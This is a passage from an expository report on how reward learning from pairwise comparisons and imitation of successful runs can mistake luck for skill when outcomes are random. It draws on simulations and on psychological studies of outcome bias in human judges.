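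Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option $a$ below 0.8 is always worth $a$. An option of 0.8 or more is worth either $2a$ or nothing, with equal chances, so its average is still $a$ and the options near 1 are best on average. In their simulation, ordinary preference learning followed the Borda count and departed from the true averages above 0.8. By the paper's formula, the risky option 0.9 has the same Borda count, 0.5, as the safe option 0.4, even though its average value is more than twice as high.

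Luck doesn't change the learned ranking if each option's deviation from its average is drawn independently from the same distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this under a mild condition that normal and uniform distributions meet. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0 on average, and a separate fair coin flip for each adds or subtracts 100. The better action is preferred in 61.6 per cent of comparisons, so the learned difference in reward is 0.47 instead of 1, but it has the right sign. The assumption that luck has the same distribution for every option roughly holds for a robot whose routes are all equally windy, but not for one choosing between a windy bridge and a sheltered road.

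No algorithm can always repair the ranking from the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons with hidden context don't always determine which option has the higher average. They also construct a case where most raters prefer the higher-average option in every pair, but the fitted scores still misorder two options.

Gölz and colleagues measure how costly the problem can get. In their model, many users with different tastes each judge a few pairs, and each user's answers follow the logistic formula. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number $\beta$ multiplies the differences between them, so a higher $\beta$ means more consistent answers. If each user judges only one pair, every method has a worst case in which the best available average utility is at least

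$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

times what the method achieves. For $\beta = 10$, that is a factor of 5. When $\beta$ is large, the ordinary fit has worst cases about twice as bad as this bound. Gölz and colleagues trace the loss to the curve of the logistic function, which is also what distorts the gambles in the table. Their bound concerns disagreement between people, however, and independent luck in each clip may not produce cases as bad as these.

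To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that outputs a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. In the simulation, the range correctly widened for the options above 0.8. A designer could then train the agent on a low point in the range, so that it avoids options that sometimes turn out badly. The agent would then refuse the bet with the rare loss of 100, but it would also refuse the mirror-image bet, which is worth taking.

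### Comparing policies by how often they win

Methods that compare whole policies without learning a reward have a similar weakness. According to *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017), most early approaches ranked one policy above another if it was more likely to produce the better trajectory. This rule rejects a policy whose high average comes from rare large rewards, as in the earlier example from Zhang and colleagues.

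Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove that such preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose policy A always earns 2, policy B earns 4 with a 40 per cent chance and otherwise 1, and policy C earns 3 with a 60 per cent chance and otherwise 0. Then A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 64 per cent of the time, and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. B has the highest average, 2.2, but no policy beats both of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an overview chapter, describes later methods that handle such cycles with rules from voting theory. These rules can select a winner but cannot recover the sizes of the rewards.

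A more cautious approach is to leave some policies unranked, as *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) does by using stochastic dominance. Roughly, one policy dominates another if it is at least as likely to meet each standard of success and more likely to meet at least one. In the coin-flip problem, the gamble is more likely to produce a win and the safe action is more likely to avoid a loss, so neither dominates.

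Xu and colleagues identify two situations in which the win rate is a reliable guide. In the first, the task has no random transitions. In the second, the chance of winning a comparison rises linearly with the difference in reward, so the average win rate depends only on the average reward and luck cancels out. But raters would have to behave strangely to produce a linear relationship. Two clips of the bet that wins 1 or loses 100 can differ by 101. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the line must be so flat that raters prefer winning 1 to getting nothing only 50.5 per cent of the time. The bet would then win 45.5 per cent of labels against the safe action, which is correctly below half. Real raters would surely notice a small win more reliably than that, which leaves less room for the probability to rise with larger differences.

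None of this is a deliberate attitude to risk. The log-odds distortion makes an agent accept small chances of disaster and refuse small chances of a very large gain, which few designers would choose. *RA-PbRL* (2024) observes that earlier theory mostly aimed at higher average reward, and it makes risk part of the goal instead, so a designer who wants a cautious agent can use that kind of method.

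### Longer clips and the wrong step

If a clip continues after the random result, a reward function that uses only states and actions can still account for that result by giving a low reward to whatever the agent does in the bad state it leads to. But the labels apply to whole clips, so the learner has to divide the credit between the gamble and what follows.

Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, test this with a small gambling task. A risky action leads to a good state with a 10 per cent chance and to a bad state otherwise. A safe action leads to a neutral state and is the better choice. In the dataset's four comparisons, a lucky gamble beats the safe action twice and an unlucky gamble once, and the safe action beats an unlucky gamble once. In 500 training runs, the ordinary model predicted every label correctly,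 but in almost half of the runs it gave the risky action itself a higher reward than the safe one.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems. If the reward of the risky action rises by any amount and the rewards in the good and bad states both fall by that amount, the total reward of every clip stays the same, and so does the average value of gambling. An agent that plans two steps ahead would therefore make the same choice. If the safe clip has a total of 0, the agent gambles only if the learned total for a lucky clip is more than nine times the learned loss in an unlucky one. The four labels give no reason to expect a ratio that large. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may still find the best policy with the ordinary reward.

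Their remedy is to score each action together with what followed it. A second model, trained on unlabelled clips, estimates how often each continuation occurs, and the method averages the scores over those continuations. Averaging after scoring avoids the log-odds distortion, but it doesn't solve the problem of unanimous labels. If the learner again estimates the loss of 100 at only 3.4, the 90 per cent bet still gets an average score of +0.56.

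With labels from human raters, the method scored 70.9 on a simulated task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, while the ordinary model scored 14.1. On one of the walking tasks, the method scored slightly worse, 64.1 against 69.5. These benchmarks don't isolate luck, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from handling luck better.

A good result can also reflect skilful play later in the clip. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, consider clips from many policies, with no record of which policy produced each one. A learner that assumes one optimal policy produced them all can attribute differences in skill to chance, the reverse of mistaking luck for skill. They therefore label each clip with its policy and use that policy to calculate regret. Recording the policy is easy when the designer's own agents produce the clips, but often impossible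 for data from elsewhere. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on this work, notes that confusion from random transitions doesn't arise in its setting.

### Rare results in small samples

All the formulas above assume that every result appears in the data as often as its probability implies. If the bet with a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 is run ten times, the chance of no loss is 35 per cent ($0.9^{10}$). The raters then see only ten small wins. It takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one loss, and about 3,000 runs if the chance of a loss is 1 in 1,000.

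These numbers are large compared with real labelling budgets. A typical robot task in 2017 used 700 comparisons, or 1,400 clips. If each clip had shown somebody buying a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, there would have been a 25 per cent chance that no clip showed a win.

Collecting new labels during training reduces this problem. An agent whose learned reward favors the bet will take it often and soon lose, and raters can then see the loss. Kaufmann and colleagues report evidence from several studies that reward models work better when designers keep updating them in this way. With a fixed dataset, the neural network has to extrapolate the reward for the disaster from other states, and that estimate may not be tested until after deployment.

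The opposite problem arises when lucky clips are too common in the data. In the four comparisons used by Gao and colleagues, three of the five gambling clips end well, although the true chance is 10 per cent. For the ordinary lottery ticket, a reward model that ignores results favours buying only if at least 43 per cent of the ticket clips show winners. Recording customers at random would not produce that share, but a highlight reel could, as could a program that selects clips for their surprising results. The familiar worry about lucky clips is justified in these cases.

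### Comparisons that distort the odds

The defence by averaging also assumes that the agent plans with the true odds. An agent that acts in the real environment experiences those odds directly, but some agents plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the outcome of each action. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training such a model on comparisons can distort its outcome probabilities even if every answer is truthful.

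In a simulation by Shi and colleagues, a robot arm pushes a small cube past an object that it must not touch. Hidden differences in friction, delay and position produce 80 equally likely versions of each push, so the true probabilities of 12 possible outcomes are known exactly. The researchers first trained a language model on these probabilities, and its risk estimates were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points in new layouts. They then trained it further on comparisons. For each comparison, a program drew a real outcome at random and picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. After logistic training on these answers, the model assigned 33 to 43 per cent of its probability to outcomes that did not occur in any of the 80 versions.

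A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a ball lands on the left or the right with equal chances, and never in the middle. If the candidates are "left" and "middle", "left" is closer when the ball lands on the left, and "middle" is closer when it lands on the right. Each candidate wins half the time. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the logistic fit gives all three positions a probability of one third. The middle wins comparisons because it is near both outcomes, even though the ball never lands there.

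More data doesn't help, because the error comes from the training objective. Shi and colleagues calculated this endpoint before training, and it predicted where the model ended up. A different objective, which took the program's comparison rule into account, learned from the same answers without the shift. This requires knowing exactly how the judge decides, which is rarely possible with people. The result about Borda counts assumes randomly chosen pairs, but most candidates in this experiment came from the model's own predictions, and the fitted ranking differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions.

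The practical loss was smaller than one would expect from the shift in probability. The model overestimated the danger, so a robot with a fixed safety threshold rejected pushes it should have carried out. It lost about 3 points of utility per decision, on a scale where a successful push is worth 100. Choosing a new threshold removed the loss, but this required knowing the true probabilities, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. When Shi and colleagues excluded four physically impossible outcomes, about 29 percentage points of probability still moved to outcomes that never occurred, but the average loss fell below 1 point of utility.

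## Simulated tests in tasks with random outcomes

The coin-flip proof assumes unlimited labels from a rater who never errs. Knox and colleagues also ran a simulation with a limited number of labels, some of them noisy, and partial return failed in that simulation too.

The simulation used 5-by-5 grids in which the agent loses 1 point for each move to an ordinary cell. One cell is a safe exit worth 50 points. One, two or seven other cells are risky exits, each of which gives either a higher or a lower number of points with equal probability. Reaching any exit ends the task, and nothing else in the grid is random.

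A program acted as the rater and labelled 3,000 pairs of segments per grid. Each segment had a random starting cell and three random actions. The program compared segments by partial return or by regret, either without noise or with the usual logistic noise. The learner then fitted a reward function using the same score as the program, always with the logistic formula. Knox and colleagues count the resulting policy as near-optimal if it scores above 0.9 on a scale where the best policy scores 1 and random moves score 0.

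The table shows the number of grids, out of ten, in which the learned policy was near-optimal. The average value of each gamble is half the win plus half the loss.

| Win / loss | Average | Better exit | Regret, noiseless | Regret, noisy | Partial return, noiseless | Partial return, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −50 | −24.5 | Safe | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 / −50 | 475 | Risky | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
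| 100 / −1 | 49.5 | Safe, by half a point | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 / −1,000 | −450 | Safe | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The regret model succeeded in every grid with random outcomes. In comparable tests without chance, the regret and partial return models performed much more similarly. With 3,000 labels in those tests, the regret model led to near-optimal policies in 96 of 100 randomly generated grids, and the partial return model did so in 91.

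Only two of the four gambles test for the problem. In the first row, even a win is worth less than the safe exit, so a learner that has only the order of the outcomes can make the right choice. In the third row, the two kinds of exit differ by half a point, which is less than the penalty for one step, so a good agent usually takes the nearest exit.

The other two rows involve opposite mistakes. With a prize of 1,000 and a loss of 50, the agent should gamble, so a failing policy turns down a good bet. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 1,000, the agent should play safe, so a failing policy takes a very bad bet. Knox and colleagues don't report what the failed policies did, but the only other way to fail this badly is to wander without reaching an exit.

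### Why noisy labels rescued only one gamble

The labels contain almost no information to distinguish these two gambles. In both cases a win beats the safe exit, the safe exit beats walking around for three steps, and walking around beats a loss. Any two of these kinds of segment differ by at least 47 points, so even the noisy program almost never reverses their order. This is the saturation problem described earlier. The same reward function fits the labels from both gambles equally well, although only one gamble is worth taking.

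A learner that treats the two gambles alike can be right about only one, which matches the noisy results. Evenly spaced rewards may explain why it was right about the bad gamble. Suppose the learner gives 3 points for a win, 2 for the safe exit, 1 for walking around and 0 for a loss. The gamble is then worth 1.5 on average, less than the safe exit, so the agent always plays safe, which is correct when the loss is 1,000 but wrong when the prize is 1,000.

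Saturation doesn't explain why noiseless labels led to failure with both gambles. An agent that always played safe would have passed one of the tests, and an agent that always gambled would have passed the other. The failed policies may have done something in between, such as heading for whichever exit was nearest.

The penalty for each step could explain this behaviour. Leaving by the same exit one step earlier scores 1 point more. The noiseless program always picks leaving earlier, so the learned penalty can keep growing until it outweighs the choice of exit. The noisy program picks leaving earlier only 73 per cent of the time, which keeps the learned penalty near 1. This explanation is a conjecture, and checking it would require the learned rewards.

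The short segments also make the test harder for partial return. If segments lasted 60 steps, walking around for a whole segment would lose 60 points, which is worse than losing 50 at once but better than losing 1,000. Winning on the last step would total 41 points with a prize of 100 and 941 with a prize of 1,000, compared with 50 for taking the safe exit immediately. The order of the segments would therefore differ between the two gambles, so it could be possible to tell them apart even from noiseless labels. In practice, random moves in such a small grid would seldom take that long to reach an exit.

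A less consistent rater could also help, as in the coin-flip problem, but Knox and colleagues didn't vary the rater's consistency in this test.

Each model learned from labels it had generated itself, so regret's perfect score isn't evidence of how people judge segments. As in the proof, the regret labels came from a rater that already knew which exit was better. The test shows that a learner can learn which exit is better from 3,000 of these labels, even when it only approximates regret.

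### Policies that imitate lucky runs

The same confusion of luck with skill appears in a method that uses no human comparisons. A Decision Transformer is trained on recorded runs to predict the next action from what has happened so far and the total reward received over the rest of the run. To use it, a designer specifies a high total, and the model takes the actions that usually preceded such a total in the recordings. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* that this can fail badly when outcomes are partly random.

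The simplest example has three actions. One always gives 1 point, and the other two are gambles that lose points on average. The recordings come from a policy that picks each action a third of the time. One of the gambles gives 1 point half the time but averages −2.5, so its other result must be −6.

Suppose the designer asks for a total of 1. All the runs with the safe action earned that total, and so did half the runs with this gamble. Among the runs that earned 1 point, two thirds therefore used the safe action and one third used the gamble. A policy that copies these proportions earns

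$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

on average, although the safe action guarantees 1 point. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. Selecting runs by their results removes the losing gambles from view, so the copied runs come from an imaginary world in which this gamble always pays.

Imitation is more vulnerable to luck than reward learning because an agent that only copies successful runs has no later stage in which to learn from its losses.

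Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of imitation reliably achieves a target only if, given the history of a run so far, knowing that the run met the target doesn't help predict what the environment will do next. A total of 1 point violates this condition because it means the gamble won. An earlier version of the theorem considered only the latest state and action instead of the whole history, and Paster and colleagues corrected it after other researchers found a counterexample.

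### Replacing results with averages

Their remedy, called ESPER, replaces each run's actual total with the average total of similar runs. To find similar runs, one network sorts the runs into groups, and a second network is trained to predict from those groups what the environment will do next. The first network learns to make the groups useless for that prediction but useful for predicting the agent's actions. Runs with the same behaviour should therefore end up in the same group, whether they were lucky or not.

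ESPER then calculates the average total for each group and trains a policy to imitate runs from groups with a requested average. In the gambling example, each action can have its own group. Only the safe action averages 1 point, so requesting 1 point leads to the safe action. Like regret, ESPER replaces actual outcomes with expected ones, but its averages describe the recorded behaviour rather than optimal play.

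Paster and colleagues tested this on the gambling example and two harder games, each with a maximum average score of 1:

- In the gambling example, ESPER scored 1.0 and the Decision Transformer scored −0.02.
- In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20 per cent chance of failing to use the rightmost column when it should. Half the recorded games came from a player who simply stacked pieces there and hoped. ESPER scored 0.99. The paper gives two different scores for the Decision Transformer, 0.8 in its table of results and 0.2 in the text.
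- In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81 per cent of games and the Decision Transformer 57 per cent. Increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million steps, did not improve imitation by actual totals.

Conservative Q-Learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also scored 1.0 in the gambling example, so avoiding lucky gambles doesn't require a special grouping step. It did less well in the other two games, scoring 0.61 and 0.70, but all these comparisons rest on only three training runs per method. ESPER also needs a good model of the environment, and its two competing networks can be difficult to train.

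### When copying successes is safe

Later work has narrowed the claim that imitating successful runs fails when outcomes are random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the gambling example and lists strong conditions for this method to find an optimal policy, including an almost deterministic environment. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) asks instead whether the imitator at least outperforms the policy that produced the recorded runs.

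Russo proves that copying successful runs never does worse than the original policy, provided that each run either succeeds or fails and the goal is to succeed as often as possible. Under these conditions, luck makes the method change the policy too little. In one example, the original policy chooses at random between two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. Copying the successful runs raises the success rate only from 50 to 50.005 per cent, which is 1 per cent of the possible improvement, because lucky successes are almost as common with the worse action.

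The gambling example fits this pattern, although the imitator's −0.17 is poor compared with a guaranteed 1 point. If the worst gamble averages −5, the lowest average that ESPER reached there, the random policy that produced the recordings earned about −2.17 per run, so the imitator still improved on the data.

The danger arises when "success" misrepresents the goal. Suppose success in the coin-flip problem means earning more than zero. Only winning gambles qualify, so the imitator always gambles, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Russo describes a way to take the sizes of the rewards into account by rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1, then counting each run as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled reward.

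With a prize of 11, a win always counts as a success, a loss never does, and the safe action counts 10 times in 21. If the recordings contain as many gambles as safe choices, the imitator gambles 51.2 per cent of the time. With a prize of 9, it gambles 48.7 per cent of the time. These are original calculations. In both cases, the policy now moves slightly in the right direction.

A strict definition of success can also help, up to a point. Russo considers 100 actions with rewards between 0 and 1. One is reliably good and averages 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often give rewards near 0 or 1. If success means a reward above 0.8, the good action succeeds about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a typical volatile action. If it means a reward above 0.99, the good action succeeds about 1.5 per cent of the time and a typical volatile action about 6.4 per cent, so imitation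 favours the volatile actions. Russo finds that raising the threshold at first improves the imitator's average reward but eventually lowers it below the original policy's.

### Recent simulations of preference learning

Many common benchmarks can't reveal these problems. Paster and colleagues point out that Atari games and the simulated robots of the MuJoCo physics program are deterministic or nearly so. Christiano and colleagues used both in their 2017 experiments, so their success is weak evidence that the method works when outcomes depend on chance.

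Recent papers often discuss random transitions without isolating them in experiments. Assmus and colleagues designed their method for stochastic tasks but ran their control experiments on MuJoCo robots. Their simulated rater judged each segment partly by the rewards that followed it in the recorded run, so any luck after the segment would have affected its score. The rater also judged every pair 50 times, which gives more information about the size of the gap between the two segments than a single label does. Cho and colleagues varied the mixture of policies behind their simulated robot data, which tests whether a learner can recognise differences in skill, but not how it handles different amounts of chance.

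In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) analyse theoretically how to learn from comparisons in tasks with random transitions. Their algorithm slightly alters the current policy and has the rater compare batches of runs from the old and new versions. It then moves the policy toward or away from the change, according to a majority vote over many such comparisons. It doesn't require knowledge of how the rater's error rate depends on the difference in reward.

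Zhang and Ying prove an upper limit on how far apart two policies must be for the rater to distinguish them reliably. This limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes about four times as many runs per batch. They acknowledge that people may not be able to add up the results of a large batch accurately, a difficulty that a simulated rater doesn't have.

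## Outcome bias in experiments and in professional judgment

The simulated raters in these tests followed a rule their programmers chose. Nobody knows in advance which rule a human rater follows, but since the 1980s psychologists have studied the closely related question of how much the result of a decision changes people's opinion of it.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, report five experiments with 241 people on how a decision's outcome affects judgments of the decision. They call this effect outcome bias only if the judge already knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, so that the outcome is the only extra information.

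### Medical decisions

In a typical case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

Twenty undergraduates rated 15 cases of this kind on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to judge the thinking behind each decision. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. When the patient had made the decision himself, the averages were 1.00 and 0.75.

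Each student rated both versions of a case, with other cases in between. They rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of pairs, the failed version higher in 9 per cent, and both the same in 46 per cent. Many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the true effect is probably larger.

A second medical experiment tested whether outcome bias arises because a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. The 41 participants rated each decision and the importance of the arguments for and against it. The outcome shifted the importance ratings in the expected direction when a physician had chosen surgery, but not measurably when the patient had chosen it or when the decision was about a diagnostic test. Outcome bias appeared in those cases too, so attention explains only part of it.

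The table covers the four experiments that used rating scales. The last column shows the average gap divided by how much the gap varied between people. These values were calculated for this report from the published test statistics.

| What people rated | People | Gap between good and bad results | Length of scale | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical decisions, first experiment | 20 | 0.70 | 6 | 0.90 |
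| Surgery chosen by a physician | 39 | 4.97 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Surgery chosen by the patient | 41 | 4.15 | 60 | 0.35 |
| Decisions about a diagnostic test | 41 | 3.50 | 60 | 0.59 |
| Gambles, by the result of the chosen option | 40 | 9.91 | 60 | 0.85 |
| Gambles, by the result of the rejected option | 39 | 5.03 | 60 | 0.66 |
| Medical decisions, with stricter instructions | 29 | 2.90 | 60 | 0.39 |
| The physician's future competence | 25 | 3.41 | 100 | 0.45 |

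Outcomes shifted the average rating by 3 to 17 per cent of the scale. The effect is consistent but moderate, and far too small to show that people consider only the outcome.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

There is an obvious defence of the people in these experiments. In ordinary life we rarely know what a decision-maker knew, and a bad result is then a reason to suspect a bad decision. Bayes' rule gives the size of that reason:

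$$\frac{P(\text{good decision}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{bad decision}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{good decision})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{bad decision})}\times\frac{P(\text{good decision})}{P(\text{bad decision})}$$

As an invented example, suppose half of all physicians select patients carefully and lose 8 per cent of them in surgery, while the other half select carelessly and lose 20 per cent. After a death, the chance that the physician was careful falls from 50 to 29 per cent. After a success, it rises only to 53 per cent, because most operations succeed either way. Someone who already knows what the physician knew and how good the choice was can infer nothing more about the decision from the result, and should ignore it.

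A judge can also learn about the odds from an outcome. In Baron and Hershey's example, drawing a red card from an unknown deck suggests that the deck contains many red cards, whereas drawing one from an ordinary deck and putting it back adds no new information. What the judge learns can help with later decisions of the same type, but it doesn't make the original decision any better or worse.

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, later asked when such judgments are justified. According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, they objected that research in this area had not established that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz replied that the practice can be studied without settling that question. Both points matter for reward learning. A designer first needs to know what raters respond to, whether or not they should. But raters' answers carry different information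 if they use the outcome as evidence about the decision than if they simply like good outcomes.

The first two medical experiments are open to this defence. A reader could imagine that the physician had seen something in the patient's file, or that a death suggests poor surgical skill. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore specified that the physician who decides never performs the operation, that the death rates describe the hospital's own staff, and that there is nothing more to find out. The gap shrank but remained. It also appeared when people predicted the physician's future competence as if to help prospective patients choose a doctor.

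### Gambles with known odds

Games of chance leave less room for hidden knowledge. Forty people rated decisions about money after reading that a fair roulette wheel determined every result and that the decision-maker knew no more than they did. In one case, a man could choose between a certain 200 dollars and an 80 per cent chance of 300 dollars. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

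The result of the option he turned down also mattered. If he took the 200 dollars, his rating was 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. A rater who compares two clips is in a similar position, because the second clip can show what a different choice would have led to.

Baron and Hershey's published averages also show how much the choice itself affected the ratings. The table below gives the average rating for choosing the riskier option minus the average rating for choosing the safer one, a difference calculated for this report. In the second row, the safer option is also a gamble, and it pays out in every version.

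| Options | Riskier option wins | Riskier option loses |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 300 dollars, or 200 for certain | −1.8 | −21.6 |
| 20% chance of 300 dollars, or 25% chance of 200 | +8.1 | −1.6 |
| 50% chance of 200 dollars, or 100 for certain | −9.4 | −27.0 |
| 10% chance of 200 dollars, or 20 for certain | −6.6 | −18.8 |

People seem to have combined a view of the choice, including some dislike of risk, with a reaction to the result. The result shifted the comparison by 10 to 20 points; if people had judged only the decision, the two columns would be identical. They didn't judge only the money either, since that would have made every number on the left positive and every number on the right negative. Wherever certain money was on offer, people rated the man who took it above the man who gambled and ended up with more. Luck changed which choice got the higher rating only in the second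 row.

### A case where the loser decided better

The last of the five experiments compared the influence of a decision's quality with that of its result. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a class on decision-making to imagine another student who picks a deck of cards for both of them. A red card wins each of them 20 dollars, and a black card wins nothing. One deck is ordinary, with 26 red and 26 black cards that both students have checked. The other deck has an unknown mixture. The imagined student tries one deck, then switches to the second, and wins both times or loses both times. Each subject saw only one version, then said whether they would let this student make two more choices for them, and at what price.

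When the mystery deck comes first, the loser makes the better decisions. A black card is evidence that the mystery deck has few red cards, so it makes sense to switch to the ordinary deck. The winner should have stayed with the mystery deck, because a red card is evidence that it has many. The subjects nevertheless tended to judge by the winnings. After two wins, 13 became more willing to let the student decide and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. The pattern was the same but weaker in versions that began with the ordinary deck.

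Sixty per cent of the class didn't change their answers. Many explained that the results were pure luck, so much of the class judged as a decision theorist would.

Baron and Hershey acknowledge that people might still doubt what an experimenter tells them about the decision-maker's knowledge. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, reduced that doubt by having people play for real money. One player, in effect a worker, could spend money to raise a second player's chance of winning a prize. The second player, in effect the employer, saw exactly how much the worker had spent and could then pay to punish the worker. Because the employer knew the spending and the rest was chance, the employer could learn nothing more about the worker's effort from winning or losing.

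Employers still punished bad luck as much as they punished a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. When they had to decide before learning the result, their punishments depended twice as strongly on effort. Knowing the result therefore led employers to reward luck and made them less sensitive to what the worker had done. Few of them tried to prevent this. Nearly 90 per cent looked at the result before deciding when looking was free, and 30 per cent paid to look.

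Disappointment can't be the whole explanation, because outsiders who had no share in the prize punished bad luck just as heavily. Punishment differs somewhat from a judgment of quality, though, and Baron and Hershey accept that a general rule of punishing by result can make sense. Brownback and Kuhn therefore also asked outsiders to guess a worker's average effort over all rounds. Bad luck in the one round they saw lowered their guess as much as a 0.25 standard deviation drop in effort did. Luck therefore distorted beliefs too, but its effect relative to that of effort was much smaller than it was for punishment.

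### The 2023 replication and what people think they should do

The first medical experiment is famous but had only 20 participants, all students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of it with 692 people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. They used only the bypass operation, in four versions that varied whether the physician or the patient decided and whether the operation succeeded or failed. Each participant saw only one version (a between-participants design), so nobody could remember and repeat an earlier rating. In the 1988 experiment, each participant rated every version (a within-participants design).

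| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Gap in 2023 | Same gap in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

The 2023 gaps are 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. If ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 1.10 would mean that a randomly chosen person who read about a success gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who read about a failure about 78 per cent of the time. These standardised figures aren't comparable with those in the first table, because the two designs measure variation differently. The gaps in the last two columns are all on the same seven-point scale, and they grew.

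Some of that growth may come from the procedure. Before giving a rating, participants had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues note that this could have drawn attention to the result or given participants a clue about what the researchers wanted. Moral objections may also have widened the gap for physicians. Some participants thought the patient should have made the choice, and 29 gave ethical reasons after the physician's failure, compared with 16 after the success.

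The replication shows that the effect is large and reliable in this scenario, but it doesn't answer the objection about hidden knowledge, because the scenario itself is open to that objection. The answer has to come from the evidence on roulette wheels, card decks and visible effort. The replication also had no version without a result, so we can't tell whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

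Aiyer and colleagues added three questions. Participants rated the decision-maker as more responsible after a success than after a failure (6.01 against 5.51 on a seven-point scale). This is surprising, because earlier research found that people assign more blame for worse accidents. Participants also thought it more likely after a success that most people would have made the same choice (4.04 against 3.78 on a five-point scale). In an exploratory analysis, this belief about what others would choose accounted for roughly 15 per cent of the outcome bias.

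Participants in the two studies disagreed sharply about whether the result should count. In 1988, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment. Seven said that it should not and one was unsure. The seven showed the bias anyway, including people who were confident that they had ignored the result. In the experiment with stricter instructions, 29 of 33 people said that results were irrelevant to the quality of the decision. In 2023, the average answer was above 4 in every group, on a scale where 5 means the result should definitely count. Only 44 participants said that it should not. (The paper's discussion at one point describes these 44 as holding the opposite view.) Their ratings still differed by 0.75 points between success and failure, though with so few people the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

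The difference in designs may explain the disagreement. People who have just rated the same operation twice, once with a death and once without, can easily see that only the result changed, while those who have read about one death and condemned the decision have less reason to think of luck and may defend their rating by saying that results matter. Whatever the reason, most people in the larger study would not have accepted that they were making a mistake, so a designer who wants raters to judge decisions rather than results can't assume that they already intend to.

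### Two cases side by side

Raters of agent behaviour usually see two clips together. *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found that judging cases side by side made outcome bias worse. The researchers had expected direct comparison to reduce the bias by giving people a chance to notice that someone had chosen well and been unlucky.

Sezer and colleagues asked participants to evaluate a person with fair intentions whose action turned out badly, a person with selfish intentions whose action turned out well, or both together. Those who saw both gave more weight to outcomes than those who saw only one. The pattern also held when people rewarded or punished the two individuals, judged how valuable it would be to deal with them again, or recommended how to divide funds between investment managers. Drawing attention to intentions before revealing the outcomes helped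 people who saw both cases overcome the bias. Sezer and colleagues infer that seeing the cases together had made it harder to attend to intentions.

Other researchers have accused Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, of falsifying data in other studies, which she denies. Her three co-authors say on Many Co-Authors, a website that documents who handled the data in Gino's joint papers, that she did not collect the data for any of these experiments.

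The evidence is mixed. Brownback and Kuhn describe a 1995 experiment by Sally Blount in which outcomes mattered less when people could compare one person's intentions with those of others. The gaps from the bypass operation were also smaller in 1988, when each student saw both results, than in 2023, when each participant saw one. This comparison isn't a clean test, because the studies also differed in participants and procedure, and the students saw the two versions at different times.

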